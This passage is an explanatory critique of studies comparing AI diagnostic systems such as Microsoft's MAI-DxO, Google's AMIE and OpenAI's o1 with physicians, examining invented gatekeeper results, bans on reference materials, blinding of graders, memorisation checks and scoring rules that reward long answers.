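A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. The judge was OpenAI's model o3, which also powered Microsoft's best system, so it might have favoured answers phrased like its own. To check this, physicians at Microsoft graded 112 answers, half from the system and half from the study's physicians. They disagreed with the judge on only five, and in four of those the judge had been too strict. So few errors could not produce a gap of 60 points.

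Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five physicians. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper tests and one checks the others' work for errors. The panel then agrees on the next question, test or diagnosis.

### Results the gatekeeper made up

Participants in early trials often asked for facts that the published case did not contain. The gatekeeper at first answered "Not Available", but that was a clue, because a test that the write-up never mentions probably has little to do with the diagnosis. The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case, without telling the participant it was invented. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 replies, some real and some invented. They flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the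 diagnosis.

A transcript in the preprint shows how much a diagnosis can depend on invented results. For a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, MAI-DxO first proposed IgG4-related disease, an inflammatory condition. The gatekeeper invented a normal result for the relevant blood test. MAI-DxO then moved Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of immune cells, to the top of its list and named the cells that would prove it in a biopsy. When it ordered the biopsy, the gatekeeper invented a report describing those cells. The gatekeeper also invented leg X-rays with the bone changes that MAI-DxO had listed as typical of the disease.

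The gatekeeper's invented results may match those the real patient would have had, since it had the diagnosis. But in a real test, a needle can miss the diseased tissue, or a pathologist can find the sample inconclusive. A model given the diagnosis and asked for a consistent result will probably produce a textbook one, so tests in SDBench may be more conclusive than they would be in a hospital. That favours whoever orders more of them. Physicians ordered an average of 7.2 tests per case, and among both physicians and models, those with higher costs tended to be more accurate.

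A comparison with CPC-Bench, which draws on the same series of conferences, suggests the same thing. In CPC-Bench, o3 received the complete written cases and ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of them. In SDBench, o3 began with only two or three sentences about each case and diagnosed 78.6% correctly without Microsoft's panel. Differences in cases, instructions and grading may explain some of the gap. Another likely cause is that a conference write-up usually leaves out the test that settled the diagnosis, whereas an SDBench participant can order that test and read the result.

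Researchers can avoid inventing findings by using hospital records and telling the AI system when a result is missing. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) does this with 1,834 patients who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. If the system orders a test with no result on file, it is told only that no result is available and is still charged for the test. But a missing result suggests that the treating physicians saw no need for the test, which is a clue that Microsoft wanted to remove.

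Both methods have flaws, but the effect of invented results is easy to measure because Microsoft's transcripts mark each reply as real or synthetic. The researchers could report physicians' and models' accuracy separately for cases in which the decisive finding was real.

### Why the physicians had no reference materials

The preprint's physicians were 21 generalists from the US and the UK with a median of 12 years' experience. They used the same gatekeeper as the models, through a chat window. They averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source.

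The main reason for the ban was that the cases are online, so a physician who searched for a few unusual findings might land on the article that contained the answer. The researchers also wanted to measure the physicians' own ability, without help from AI-written search summaries.

The first reason justifies banning open web search, but not textbooks. An offline library of textbooks and guidelines would have kept out both the published cases and the AI summaries. Physicians could still have looked up the causes of a high red-cell count or the right test for a rare infection.

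The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* notes that the physicians could not consult colleagues or specialists, or use textbooks or search. The preprint acknowledges that physicians can normally use all of these. The restriction is a particular problem for rare diseases, which a generalist may see once in a career. A family doctor isn't expected to remember the diagnostic criteria for Erdheim-Chester disease, but a good one might recognise that something was odd and look it up.

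The ban on references also arguably put the physicians at a greater disadvantage. Neither side could look anything up during a case, but a language model has already been trained on a large amount of medical text, while a physician remembers much less and relies on references to make up for it.

Models can still benefit from references. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested models on diagnostic tasks both without references and with all 59 decision trees from a textbook, including the one for the case being diagnosed. Accuracy rose considerably with the decision trees, but according to the paper, such a well-chosen reference probably overstates the benefit in practice. A study that gives physicians textbooks could give the model the same ones.

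In a before-and-after study, a ban on references can also help separate the model's effect from that of physicians' own reading. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, physicians worked first unaided and then, on the same day, with a model's suggestions, and they could not look anything up between rounds. Otherwise, a physician might have read about a disease between rounds and corrected the diagnosis, and the researchers would have credited the model.

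### Accuracy with textbooks and the internet

The *Science* version included physicians with and without reference materials, and added a second set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the figures from Microsoft's announcement. The first row shows the preprint's figures for comparison.

| Cases and physicians' resources | Physicians | MAI-DxO | Difference | Ratio |
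|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint: journal cases, no references | 19.9% | 85.5% | 65.6 points | 4.3 |
| *Science*: journal cases, no references | 22% | 83% | 61 points | 3.8 |
| *Science*: journal cases, textbooks and internet | 36% | 83% | 47 points | 2.3 |
| *Science*: emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 33 points | 1.7 |

The second and third rows differ only in what the physicians could consult. References raised their accuracy by 14 points and cut the ratio of the system's accuracy to theirs from 3.8 to 2.3, while the system's score stayed the same. The system was still far ahead, but the ban on references accounted for much of the headline ratio.

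Ratios exaggerate this kind of change because they depend heavily on the lower score. Physicians' accuracy also limits how large the ratio can be. If physicians are right 22% of the time, a perfect system would be 4.5 times as accurate, but if they are right 47% of the time, it would be only 2.1 times as accurate. An AI can therefore be four times as accurate as physicians only on a set of cases where physicians are right at most 25% of the time. The two accuracy figures and the difference between them are more informative.

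The benefit of references was larger than in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, where search raised clinicians' top-10 accuracy by about 8 points. This may be because those clinicians had the whole case in front of them, while physicians in SDBench can also use references to choose the next test. The cost figures fit this explanation. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account based on the researchers' manuscript, reports that physicians with references spent an average of $4,725 per case, compared with $2,963 for the preprint's physicians, who had none. But the two figures come from different versions of the study, so they are only weak evidence.

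The 36% may overstate how well physicians do with reference materials, because internet access could have led them to the published case, which the ban was meant to prevent. If some physicians found it, or read an AI summary above their search results, the 14-point gain includes answers that they could not have found in a textbook. Researchers can limit this by blocking the journal's website, turning off AI summaries and recording every page that physicians open. They can then recalculate the gain without any case for which a physician opened the article.

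Unpublished cases work better than any of these precautions. Physicians can search the web freely for advice on a patient whose records have never left the hospital, because there is no article about the case to find. Emergency admissions, such as those in the second set, are a natural source of these cases.

Physicians scored higher on the 325 emergency cases than on the journal cases, and the system scored slightly lower. This probably reflects differences between the cases more than the resources available to the physicians or the system. The journal chooses its conferences for their difficulty and teaching value, and none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. On such cases, a physician who sensibly considers common diseases first will often be wrong, and a model that always suggests rare diseases is not penalized for false alarms.

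The figures for physicians with reference materials are the right ones to quote when comparing the system with physicians at work, and the emergency cases are the more relevant set. The figures for physicians without reference materials measure only how much they can diagnose from memory.

### Which physicians, and how many at once

All 21 physicians in the preprint were generalists, 17 in primary care and 4 in hospitals. The researchers chose generalists because the cases range across the whole of medicine, although generalists normally refer patients like these to a specialist. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer would be right to send the patient to an oncologist, but SDBench requires the doctor to name the cancer and gives no credit for a sound referral.

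Recruiting specialists is difficult because the choice of specialist can reveal the diagnosis. If the researchers send a case to a haematologist because the patient turned out to have a blood disease, the haematologist starts with a large clue. It would be fairer to let a generalist begin each case and choose a referral based on the findings so far. A wrong referral would then count against the physicians, as it would in a hospital.

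Critics might also object that MAI-DxO is a panel while each physician worked alone. The results without the panel show how much this matters:

| Version | Accuracy | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 as several panels, with a final panel choosing the answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| GPT-5 alone (*Science* version) | 78.9% | $8,409 |
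| GPT-5 as a panel (*Science* version) | 83.2% | $5,430 |

A single panel mainly reduced spending and added only 3 or 4 percentage points to each model's accuracy. Without any panel, o3 was already almost 59 points ahead of the preprint's physicians, so the panel accounts for little of the model's lead.

Working as a team might help physicians much more. As a rough illustration, suppose five physicians each have an independent 20% chance of solving a case. At least one of them would then be right in 67% of cases. A real team would do worse, because almost no one can solve some cases and the team has to recognise the right answer when one member proposes it. But the calculation shows that we cannot infer a group's accuracy from the 20% that individuals achieve.

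The preprint's data would have allowed a first test of combining physicians' answers. The physicians gave 764 diagnoses for 56 cases, or nearly 14 per case. For each case, the researchers could have drawn five answers at random and asked another physician, who did not know the published diagnosis, to pick the best one after reading what the five had found. This would resemble the several-panel version of MAI-DxO, but it would leave out the discussion that makes a team useful.

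*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* raises the question of whether researchers should compare AI with individual physicians or with hospital teams, but leaves it open. The answer depends on what the system would replace. That would be a single generalist in a remote clinic without specialists, but a team at a teaching hospital, where most of the paper's patients ended up.

The comparison also depends on how much effort the physicians put into each case. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study period, which gave them a reason to hurry. They averaged 36 cases each, at 11.8 minutes per case, or about seven hours in total. A physician would normally return to a case this puzzling over several days. Paying physicians for a fixed number of cases, however long they took, would remove the reason to hurry.

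### Different cases for the two sides

The preprint's headline compares the system's 85.5% on all 304 cases with the physicians' 19.9% on the 56 most recent. The models tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set, but MAI-DxO with o3 solved 83.9% of them. On the same 56 cases, the gap between the system and the physicians is 64 points, compared with 65.6 in the headline.

The physicians also finished different sets of the 56 cases. Each received the cases in random order and stopped at a different point, so no physician could choose the easy ones. If nobody skipped cases, the missing answers should not distort the average much.

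MAI-DxO could send the gatekeeper up to five questions or three tests at a time, while physicians sent one request at a time. When the researchers also limited the system to single requests, its accuracy was still 83.9% and its average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991. The physicians' interface therefore probably did them little harm, although typing one question after another for seven hours may tire people, and it would not tire a model.

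Case mix distorts the comparison more when each physician is given different cases. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), language models worked through real emergency visits for chest pain and had to request evidence at a cost. The strongest of ten openly available models diagnosed about half of them correctly. The researchers also tested some physicians, but each of them worked up different patients, read machine-translated records and wrote the diagnosis in Chinese. The researchers warn that translation and case mix shift the physicians' scores, and treat the scores only as a reference point. They plan a larger study in which physicians from several hospitals work up the same patients as the models.

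### Recent cases as a test for memorisation

The 56 most recent cases had two purposes. The first was to check that the developers had not fitted the system's design too closely to the cases they worked with. For this, they only had to avoid looking at the 56 cases until they had finished the system.

The second purpose was to test for memorisation. Cases published after a model's training cut-off cannot have been in its training data, so if its success came from memorising published cases, its accuracy should drop on these later ones. MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 recent cases as on the 248 older ones, and the researchers concluded that memorisation did not drive its results.

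This is good evidence, but a case can be hidden from the developers and still be in the model's training data. The preprint describes only a majority of the 56 cases as later than the models' cut-offs, so the description of them in a caption as "provably outside the training corpora" is an overstatement. A stricter analysis would sort the cases by each model's cut-off date.

The comparison of 56 recent cases with 248 older ones is also imprecise. At an accuracy of a little over 80%, the margin of error for the difference is about 11 percentage points, so memorisation that added 5 points on the older cases could easily go unnoticed.

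The comparison also assumes that the recent cases were as hard as the older ones. If the recent cases were 10 points easier, a model that remembered nothing would score 10 points higher on them, so equal scores would mean that memory had added 10 points on the older cases. The preprint's physicians read only the recent cases. If they had also read some of the older ones, the researchers could have used the change in physicians' accuracy to correct for difficulty, because physicians' training has no cut-off date in 2024.

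A more sensitive test for memorisation would use an existing version of MAI-DxO that diagnoses from the two-sentence opening summary alone, without ordering any tests. The summary rarely contains enough to identify a rare disease, so a model that repeatedly does so has probably seen the cases before. If this version did clearly better on older cases than on recent ones, that would be strong evidence of memorisation.

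Held-out cases also become less useful over time, because newer models usually have later training cut-offs. A set that was safe for o3 in 2025 gives less protection for GPT-5, and less again for its successors. The cleanest test is to run the system as soon as a case is published. The researchers did this with the case of the woman who had breathlessness and swelling, running the system on 26 June 2025, the day the case came out.

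Using recently published cases protects only against a model having memorised them. Physicians can still find the answers on the web, because an article is searchable from the day it goes online. Many physicians also read the journal and may remember a case, so researchers should ask whether they recognise each one and exclude their answers where they do.

### Google's AMIE with patient actors and in a clinic

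Google's AMIE is a conversational system that takes a patient's history by text chat and suggests diagnoses. In its early tests, AMIE and primary care physicians each interviewed trained actors who played patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) summarises those simulations as showing that AMIE's diagnostic reasoning was comparable to the physicians' and in some respects better.

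As in SDBench, the physicians and AMIE each gather their own information, so researchers don't fully control what each one knows. A physician who never asks about travel, for example, will diagnose without the travel history. This is realistic, but it makes a wrong diagnosis harder to explain, because the physician may have failed to ask the right question or misread the answer. Researchers can distinguish these errors by having physicians diagnose from AMIE's interview transcripts and AMIE from the physicians'. If physicians do much better with AMIE's transcripts than with their own, their questioning was the weakness.

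Text chat is AMIE's usual medium, but most physicians are not used to it. They can't see the patient or hear their tone of voice, and they have to type questions they would normally ask aloud. A model can write a long, courteous reply in seconds. Results from text chat are therefore weaker evidence about consultations in general than about text chat. Google has since announced a study of live video consultations, again in simulated settings (Palepu, 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*).

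An actor's first session can also affect the next one. Suppose an actor plays a man with chest pain for AMIE in the morning and for a physician in the afternoon. If AMIE asks whether the pain is worse after meals, the actor may mention meals to the physician without being asked, which gives the physician a fact that AMIE had to ask for. The actor will also have had practice in the role, and may rate the physician by comparison with AMIE.

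Randomising the order balances the effects of practice, but it does not fully balance what actors learn from the questions, because an interviewer who asks more will teach the actor more. If AMIE asks twice as many questions as the physicians, the physicians gain more from following AMIE than AMIE gains from following them, and the average will understate AMIE's advantage.

A detailed script reduces the problem by stating which facts the actor may volunteer and which the actor may give only in reply to a direct question. Using two actors for each patient avoids it, but they may play the part differently. Researchers can also analyse only the first sessions, as the chest X-ray team did with its first conditions, and accept a wider margin of error. A gatekeeper model has none of these difficulties because researchers can restart it for every participant.

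For the clinical follow-up of AMIE, Brodeur and colleagues recruited adults with urgent care appointments at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred of them chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit. The Lancet published the study on 8 October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). The published version includes the 98 patients who attended their appointments.

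AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Graders who did not know the source of each list found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the physicians' (*p* = 0.6). They rated the physicians' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's.

The physicians received AMIE's transcript, summary and list of diagnoses before they saw the patient, so these figures do not compare the two independently. Any suggestion a physician adopted made the two lists more alike, so the lack of a difference is weak evidence that AMIE would match physicians working without it. The physicians also had information AMIE lacked, because they could examine the patient and read the medical record.

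The contamination may also have affected the reference standard. The final diagnosis came from the patient's chart eight weeks after the visit, and the chart included notes by a physician who had been given AMIE's list. If the list influenced those notes, and nobody later found a reason to change them, AMIE's diagnoses were scored against a diagnosis that AMIE had helped shape. Having an expert panel determine the diagnosis from the test results and the course of the illness, without seeing either list, would avoid this.

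The study mainly tested whether patients could use AMIE safely. A supervising physician watched every chat and never had to stop one under the rules set in advance. Because there were only about 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six of the chats, and that the study had no comparison group. The sample was also favourable, because each patient had one complaint, staff had already ruled out an emergency, and patients needed a computer to take part.

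Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same Boston medical centre. According to EconoTimes, patients will talk to the system, and the researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. If the physicians record their diagnoses before they see any of the system's output, that study could provide the direct comparison that the AMIE study could not.

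## Emergency cases judged by physicians who did not know the source

In the AMIE clinic study, physicians received the model's diagnoses before they made their own. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of emergency patients, also in Boston, in which two physicians and two language models diagnosed the same patients separately. Two other physicians then graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from a person. *Science* published the study on 30 April 2026 under a title that no longer included the word "superhuman". Brodeur is also the first author of the AMIE clinic study, but the two projects are separate.

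### Three stages of an emergency visit

The researchers picked 80 patients at random from two weeks of emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and the *Science* version reports results for 76. All 80 were admitted to a general medical ward or to intensive care. The test therefore left out everyone the hospital sent home, although telling them apart from the seriously ill is a large part of triage.

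The physicians and models received each patient's record at three points and listed up to five diagnoses each time. A list counted as correct if it contained the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in any position.

| Stage | Main contents of the record | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Nurse's note, main complaint, presumptive diagnosis, vital signs | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
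| First physician encounter | Emergency doctor's history, examination and reasoning, laboratory results, imaging reports | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | Admitting team's history, examination, assessment and plan | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

OpenAI's o1 did better overall than the second model, GPT-4o. Both models are now old.

The same two physicians, both specialists in internal medicine, read every patient's case at all three stages. For the 79 patients in the preprint, that came to 237 lists per physician. The preprint does not describe the order of the readings or any washout period between them, which matters unless the physicians always read each case in order from triage.

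At triage, o1 was right about 51 of the 76 patients and Physician 1 about 42, a difference of nine. The strength of this evidence depends on how often they disagreed. If o1 alone was right about ten patients and the physician alone about one, chance would produce a gap this large in about one study in 85. With 17 and 8, the gap would still be nine patients, but chance would produce one that large in about one study in nine. A paired study should therefore report how many cases each side alone got right. This study also had only two physicians, so its result is weak evidence about physicians in general.

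In an interview in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, presents the experiment as evidence that the models' diagnostic ability holds up on real clinical records, not only on written test cases. The data support this modest claim reasonably well.

### How the researchers disguised the lists

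A physician might write "PE vs ACS, less likely GERD", while a model might write a paragraph about each disease. To hide this difference, the researchers used a program to extract the individual diagnoses from every answer, then a language model to spell out abbreviations, so that "PE" became "pulmonary embolism". Each answer became a plain ranked list of at most five diagnoses. An emergency physician compared 100 of these lists with the originals and found one error, in which the process had turned a list of diagnoses into a list of follow-up tests.

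Listing only the diagnoses removes differences in layout, length and phrasing. It also removes the reasoning and any expression of doubt, so the experiment compares only the names of diseases. Some clues to the source remain. For example, a physician may list three diagnoses where a model lists all five allowed, or a model may name a rare subtype where a physician names the general disease.

The graders were Rodman and Zahir Kanjee, two of the paper's authors. They had also set the reference standard, after reading each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, a critique in You Can Know Things by the emergency medicine resident Kristen Panthagani, says a different physician determined the correct diagnosis, but the preprint names the same two people for both jobs. If they did not know the source, any bias from holding both roles would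 have affected physicians and models about equally, so the fairness of the comparison depends heavily on the blinding.

### Whether the graders could tell

Brodeur and colleagues asked the graders to guess whether each list came from a human or an AI, and let them answer "can't tell". In the *Science* version, one grader chose "can't tell" for 83.6% of lists and the other for 94.4%. The preprint calls the blinding successful.

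The guesses that the graders did make deserve more attention. In the preprint, the first grader answered "can't tell" for 83.5% of lists and identified the source correctly for 14.8%, which leaves only 1.7% wrong. About nine in ten of this grader's guesses were therefore right, when tossing a coin would have given five in ten. The second grader was right about 2.7% of lists. Combined with the 94.4% in *Science*, this means that the second grader's guesses were right about half the time, as they would be by chance. (The preprint gives 84.6% for this grader's "can't tell" answers, which is probably a misprint.)

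So one grader could apparently recognise the source of about one list in seven. If those lists were spread evenly, they included about 11 of o1's 76 triage lists. For bias alone to create a lead of nine patients, the grader would have had to mark nearly all 11 as correct when they were wrong, and then persuade the other grader to agree. That is very unlikely, though a slight bias could have added a patient or two to the lead.

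Allowing "can't tell" makes the test less sensitive, because graders with a weak hunch can choose it instead of guessing. A stricter version would make graders name a source for every list. With 945 lists, pure guessing would give between about 47% and 53% right, so the test would detect even a slight ability to identify the source. The researchers should also ask graders what they based their guesses on. A grader who expects AI to be better may guess "AI" whenever a list is good, and will be right quite often without having recognised the source.

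### What moderate agreement does to the result

Agreement between the two graders was moderate, with a κ (kappa) of 0.51. Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The calculation is easiest to follow with 100 invented lists that two graders mark as correct or wrong:

| | Grader B: correct | Grader B: wrong |
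|---|---|---|
| Grader A: correct | 55 | 11 |
| Grader A: wrong | 11 | 23 |

The graders agree on 55 + 23 = 78 lists, or 78%. Each calls 66% of the lists correct. If they marked independently at that rate, both would say "correct" for 0.66 × 0.66 = 43.6% of lists and "wrong" for 0.34 × 0.34 = 11.6%, so they would agree on about 55% of lists by chance.

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.78 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.51

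A κ of 0.51 can therefore mean that graders disagree about more than a fifth of the answers. In this example, accuracy is 55% if both graders have to accept a list and 77% if one is enough. Brodeur and colleagues settled disagreements by discussion, which gives a single figure between the two extremes. If their graders disagreed as often as these two, they had to settle about 17 of the 76 lists from each source at each stage. By comparison, o1's triage lead over Physician 1 was only nine patients. The number of disagreements that affected accuracy may be smaller, because graders scored lists from 0 to 5 and a disagreement between 4 and 5 makes no difference to accuracy.

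Disagreement of this kind does not favour either side if the graders are blind. Random grading errors mostly make differences look smaller. For example, if a model's true accuracy is 70% and a physician's is 55%, and the graders misjudge one list in ten at random, the measured accuracies become 66% and 54%, and the gap falls from 15 points to 12. The moderate κ is therefore a reason to trust the exact percentages less, but not to think that grading errors created o1's lead. The researchers could remove much of the doubt by publishing the results based on each grader's own scores before any discussion.

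κ also depends on how varied the answers are, so comparing it between tasks can mislead. Elsewhere in the same study, two physicians agreed about 84% of diagnosis lists, which gave a κ of 0.66. They agreed about 86% of test plans, but κ was only 0.28, because nearly all the plans received the top score and chance agreement was high.

### A lead that narrowed at admission

*Science* also published a critique by Allen Li as an online letter, the full text of which is titled *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. Li calls the emergency experiment the strongest in the paper but argues that o1's advantage shrinks as information accumulates. At triage, o1 led Physician 1 by 12 points, but by admission the difference was under 3 points and not statistically significant. Li describes the figures as diagnoses placed at the top of the list, although the scoring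 accepted any of the five places.

o1's lead over the average of the two physicians did not narrow steadily. It was 14.5 points at triage, 15.1 at the first physician encounter and 7.2 at admission. Adding the emergency doctor's notes, the laboratory results and the scans therefore did not narrow the lead. It narrowed only at admission, by the equivalent of five or six patients, which could well be chance.

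If the narrowing is real, the amount of information is only one possible explanation. The kind of information also changes between the stages, although Li writes that only the amount does. At admission, the record included the admitting doctors' assessment and plan, which usually name a diagnosis. Anyone who copied that diagnosis would often be right, so the last stage partly measures agreement with the admitting doctors. Even the triage record contained a presumptive diagnosis. As with the leading referral notes in the dermatology study, the researchers could remove other people's diagnoses from copies of the records, then rerun the models and test a few new physicians on those copies.

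Panthagani offers another explanation. The two readers were internists, who normally take over at admission and seldom work at triage. Relative to o1, they did best at admission. Emergency physicians might have done better at the first two stages, and including some would test this.

They might also have done worse by this measure. Panthagani points out that emergency physicians deliberately list conditions that could kill the patient, even unlikely ones. If a patient with chest pain turns out to have heartburn, a list of five dangerous causes would count as wrong even though it served the patient well. She proposes measuring how often a model misses a deadly diagnosis. Another experiment in the paper measured something similar on 18 teaching cases. From the triage information, o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, listed a median of 92% of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which was not significantly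 higher than the share physicians listed.

The experiment tested no emergency doctors, although some headlines said that AI had beaten them. The physicians and models all worked from notes that the emergency team had written.

### Physicians scored in earlier studies

The emergency experiment was the only one of the paper's six in which physicians and models worked on the cases as part of the same study. The others used historical comparators, meaning scores from people who had taken part in earlier research. Li argues that this makes the largest gaps impossible to attribute to the model alone. The preprint's results for three of these experiments were:

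| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Earlier physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the diagnostic reasoning (share of answers with a perfect score) | 20 | 98% | 35% |
| Managing the patient (median score) | 5 | 86% | 34% |
| Diagnosing and planning next steps (median score) | 6 | 97% | 74% |

The physicians in the first row were attending physicians, and those in the other two had conventional resources such as internet search. The physicians' scores on the six diagnostic cases came from a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In all three tasks, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the same cases as the earlier physicians, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the gaps. Li's summary is mistaken about these tasks, because Li wrote that the physicians and the model worked on different cases.

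The rest of the objection holds. Different graders scored the model and the physicians, at different times, and some graders are more generous than others. The new graders could not be blinded because they marked only o1-preview's answers. They knew that every answer came from a model, and they could have known the physicians' earlier scores. In the emergency experiment, the same graders marked all the lists, which were disguised in the same way.

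A historical comparison can use many physicians without recruiting them again. The five management cases came with 199 answers from physicians who had no language model. The weakness is that different graders scored the physicians and the model, but this is easy to fix if the earlier researchers kept the answers. The new graders could mark a random sample of the old physicians' answers, mixed with the model's and put into the same format. If they gave the old answers the same scores as before, the original comparison would stand. If they scored them 10 points higher, readers would know how much of the gap to subtract. Even regrading only the saved GPT-4 answers would give some idea of how strict each set of graders was.

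Generous marking is unlikely to explain the whole difference on the management cases. In the preprint, o1-preview scored 49 points higher than physicians, with a margin of error from 32 to 66. The graders used detailed marking schemes and agreed well (κ = 0.71). But the margin accounts only for chance, not for the change of graders, so the estimate is less certain than the margin suggests.

### Scoring rules that reward length

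The management cases also produced the paper's most quoted result, a score of 89% for the model and 34% for physicians in the *Science* version. Li mainly objects that the marking scheme rewards long answers, because it adds a point or more for each listed item and deducts nothing for a useless or harmful one. One question about unexplained weight loss offers 19 points across 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient has enough food.

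The supplement to the trial that supplied the physicians' scores, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, includes one complete marking scheme. The case is worth 23 points and involves a woman who develops an irregular heartbeat after surgery. As Li says, no answer loses points, but the scheme limits what a long list can earn. For example, one question lists three optional checks and credits at most two. The scheme also rewards decisions, with 2 points for recommending treatment to prevent clots and 3 for choosing a suitable drug. GPT-4's sample answer discussed the risks at length but called a definite recommendation "challenging", so it would not earn the 2 points.

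The same supplement gives a rough measure of how much length matters. Physicians who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those who did not. Adjusting for answer length reduced the difference to 3.7 points. Each extra 100 characters was associated with a score 0.3 points higher. At that rate, o1-preview's answers would have to be about 16,000 characters longer than the physicians' for length to explain a 49-point lead.

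Length therefore probably explains some of the result, but not most of it. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from physicians, whose longer answers may have been better for other reasons, such as more careful thought. A model that lists as many items as it can might gain more points per word than a physician who explains one decision at length.

Li finds the same fault in the scoring of test plans for the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases. For a patient with Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests and consultations, including a possible bone marrow biopsy, and the plan still counted as helpful. Those tests would have cost a real patient money, taken time and caused pain. A long list did not guarantee credit, however. In another case, the model suggested 20 tests but scored zero because it left out the decisive one, a blood ammonia level.

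The diagnosis lists for those cases could be any length, and the correct diagnosis earned full marks wherever it appeared. In one example from the preprint, a skin infection that people catch from animals, the model listed anthrax first and the correct infection third, and scored 5 out of 5. Li reports that o1-preview ranked the correct diagnosis first in 66.3% of 101 cases and among the first ten in 81.2%. Any physician or model does better when more guesses count, so that gap does not by itself show bias. The scoring would be unfair only if one side gave longer lists. In the preprint's three side-by-side examples, o1-preview's lists were shorter than those of GPT-4, which missed all three diagnoses.

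The emergency experiment limited each list to five diagnoses, which removes most of the advantage of giving a longer list. A physician who listed only two or three would still have had fewer chances to include the correct diagnosis than a model that always listed five. Researchers can prevent this by asking everyone for exactly five, or by also reporting top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the first diagnosis listed is correct.

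Li also sees a pattern across the experiments, in which the model's advantage is large where scoring rewards long lists and small or absent where it rewards focused judgment. Two of the experiments do not fit this well:

- On the six diagnostic cases, the difference between the model and physicians was not significant (*p* = 0.055). But the estimated lead was 20 points, with a margin of error from just below zero to 41. A result like that is imprecise, and it gives no reason to think that the advantage was small.
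- In the experiment on probabilities, each answer was a single number, so length could not help. The model's average error was smaller than that of 553 clinicians for 11 of the 12 estimates. After a positive stress test for heart disease, for example, the reference probability was 2–11%. The model's median answer was 10.9% and the clinicians' was 70%.

A marking scheme can account for the length of answers in advance, either by subtracting points for tests that would harm the patient or by limiting physicians and models to the same number of recommendations. For example, asking for the three most important next steps would make a model prioritize, as a physician has to.

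### Memorisation in the published and unpublished cases

Brodeur and colleagues tested for memorisation by comparing o1-preview's results on cases published before and after October 2023, when its training data ended. The model's lists included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.59).

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro says that this makes contamination unlikely but cannot rule it out. The numbers are better evidence that contamination cannot be ruled out than that it is unlikely. The percentages imply about 109 earlier cases and 34 later ones, so the difference of 6 points has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Memorisation could have added 15 points to the earlier scores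 without the test detecting it. As with Microsoft's similar test, the comparison also assumes that the later cases were equally hard.

Memorisation is much less of a concern for the emergency patients, because their records came from the hospital's own system and nobody had published them as teaching cases. The six diagnostic cases have also never been public.

### The 1979 evaluation of MYCIN

Blinded grading of physicians alongside a computer goes back at least to 1979. A previous evaluation of MYCIN, an early AI program that recommended antibiotics, had been hard to interpret, partly because the graders knew which recommendations came from the program. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore blinded the graders in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), which tested the choice of treatment for meningitis before the laboratory had identified the cause.

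A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases. MYCIN received a written summary of each, and so did five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The humans could use any reference books and take as long as they liked. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

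Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions, which the researchers had put into one format and a random order. Nobody told the specialists that one prescriber was a computer. Each specialist first wrote down their own treatment, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or better, out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment, out of 10 |
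|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 |
| Treatment the patient received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

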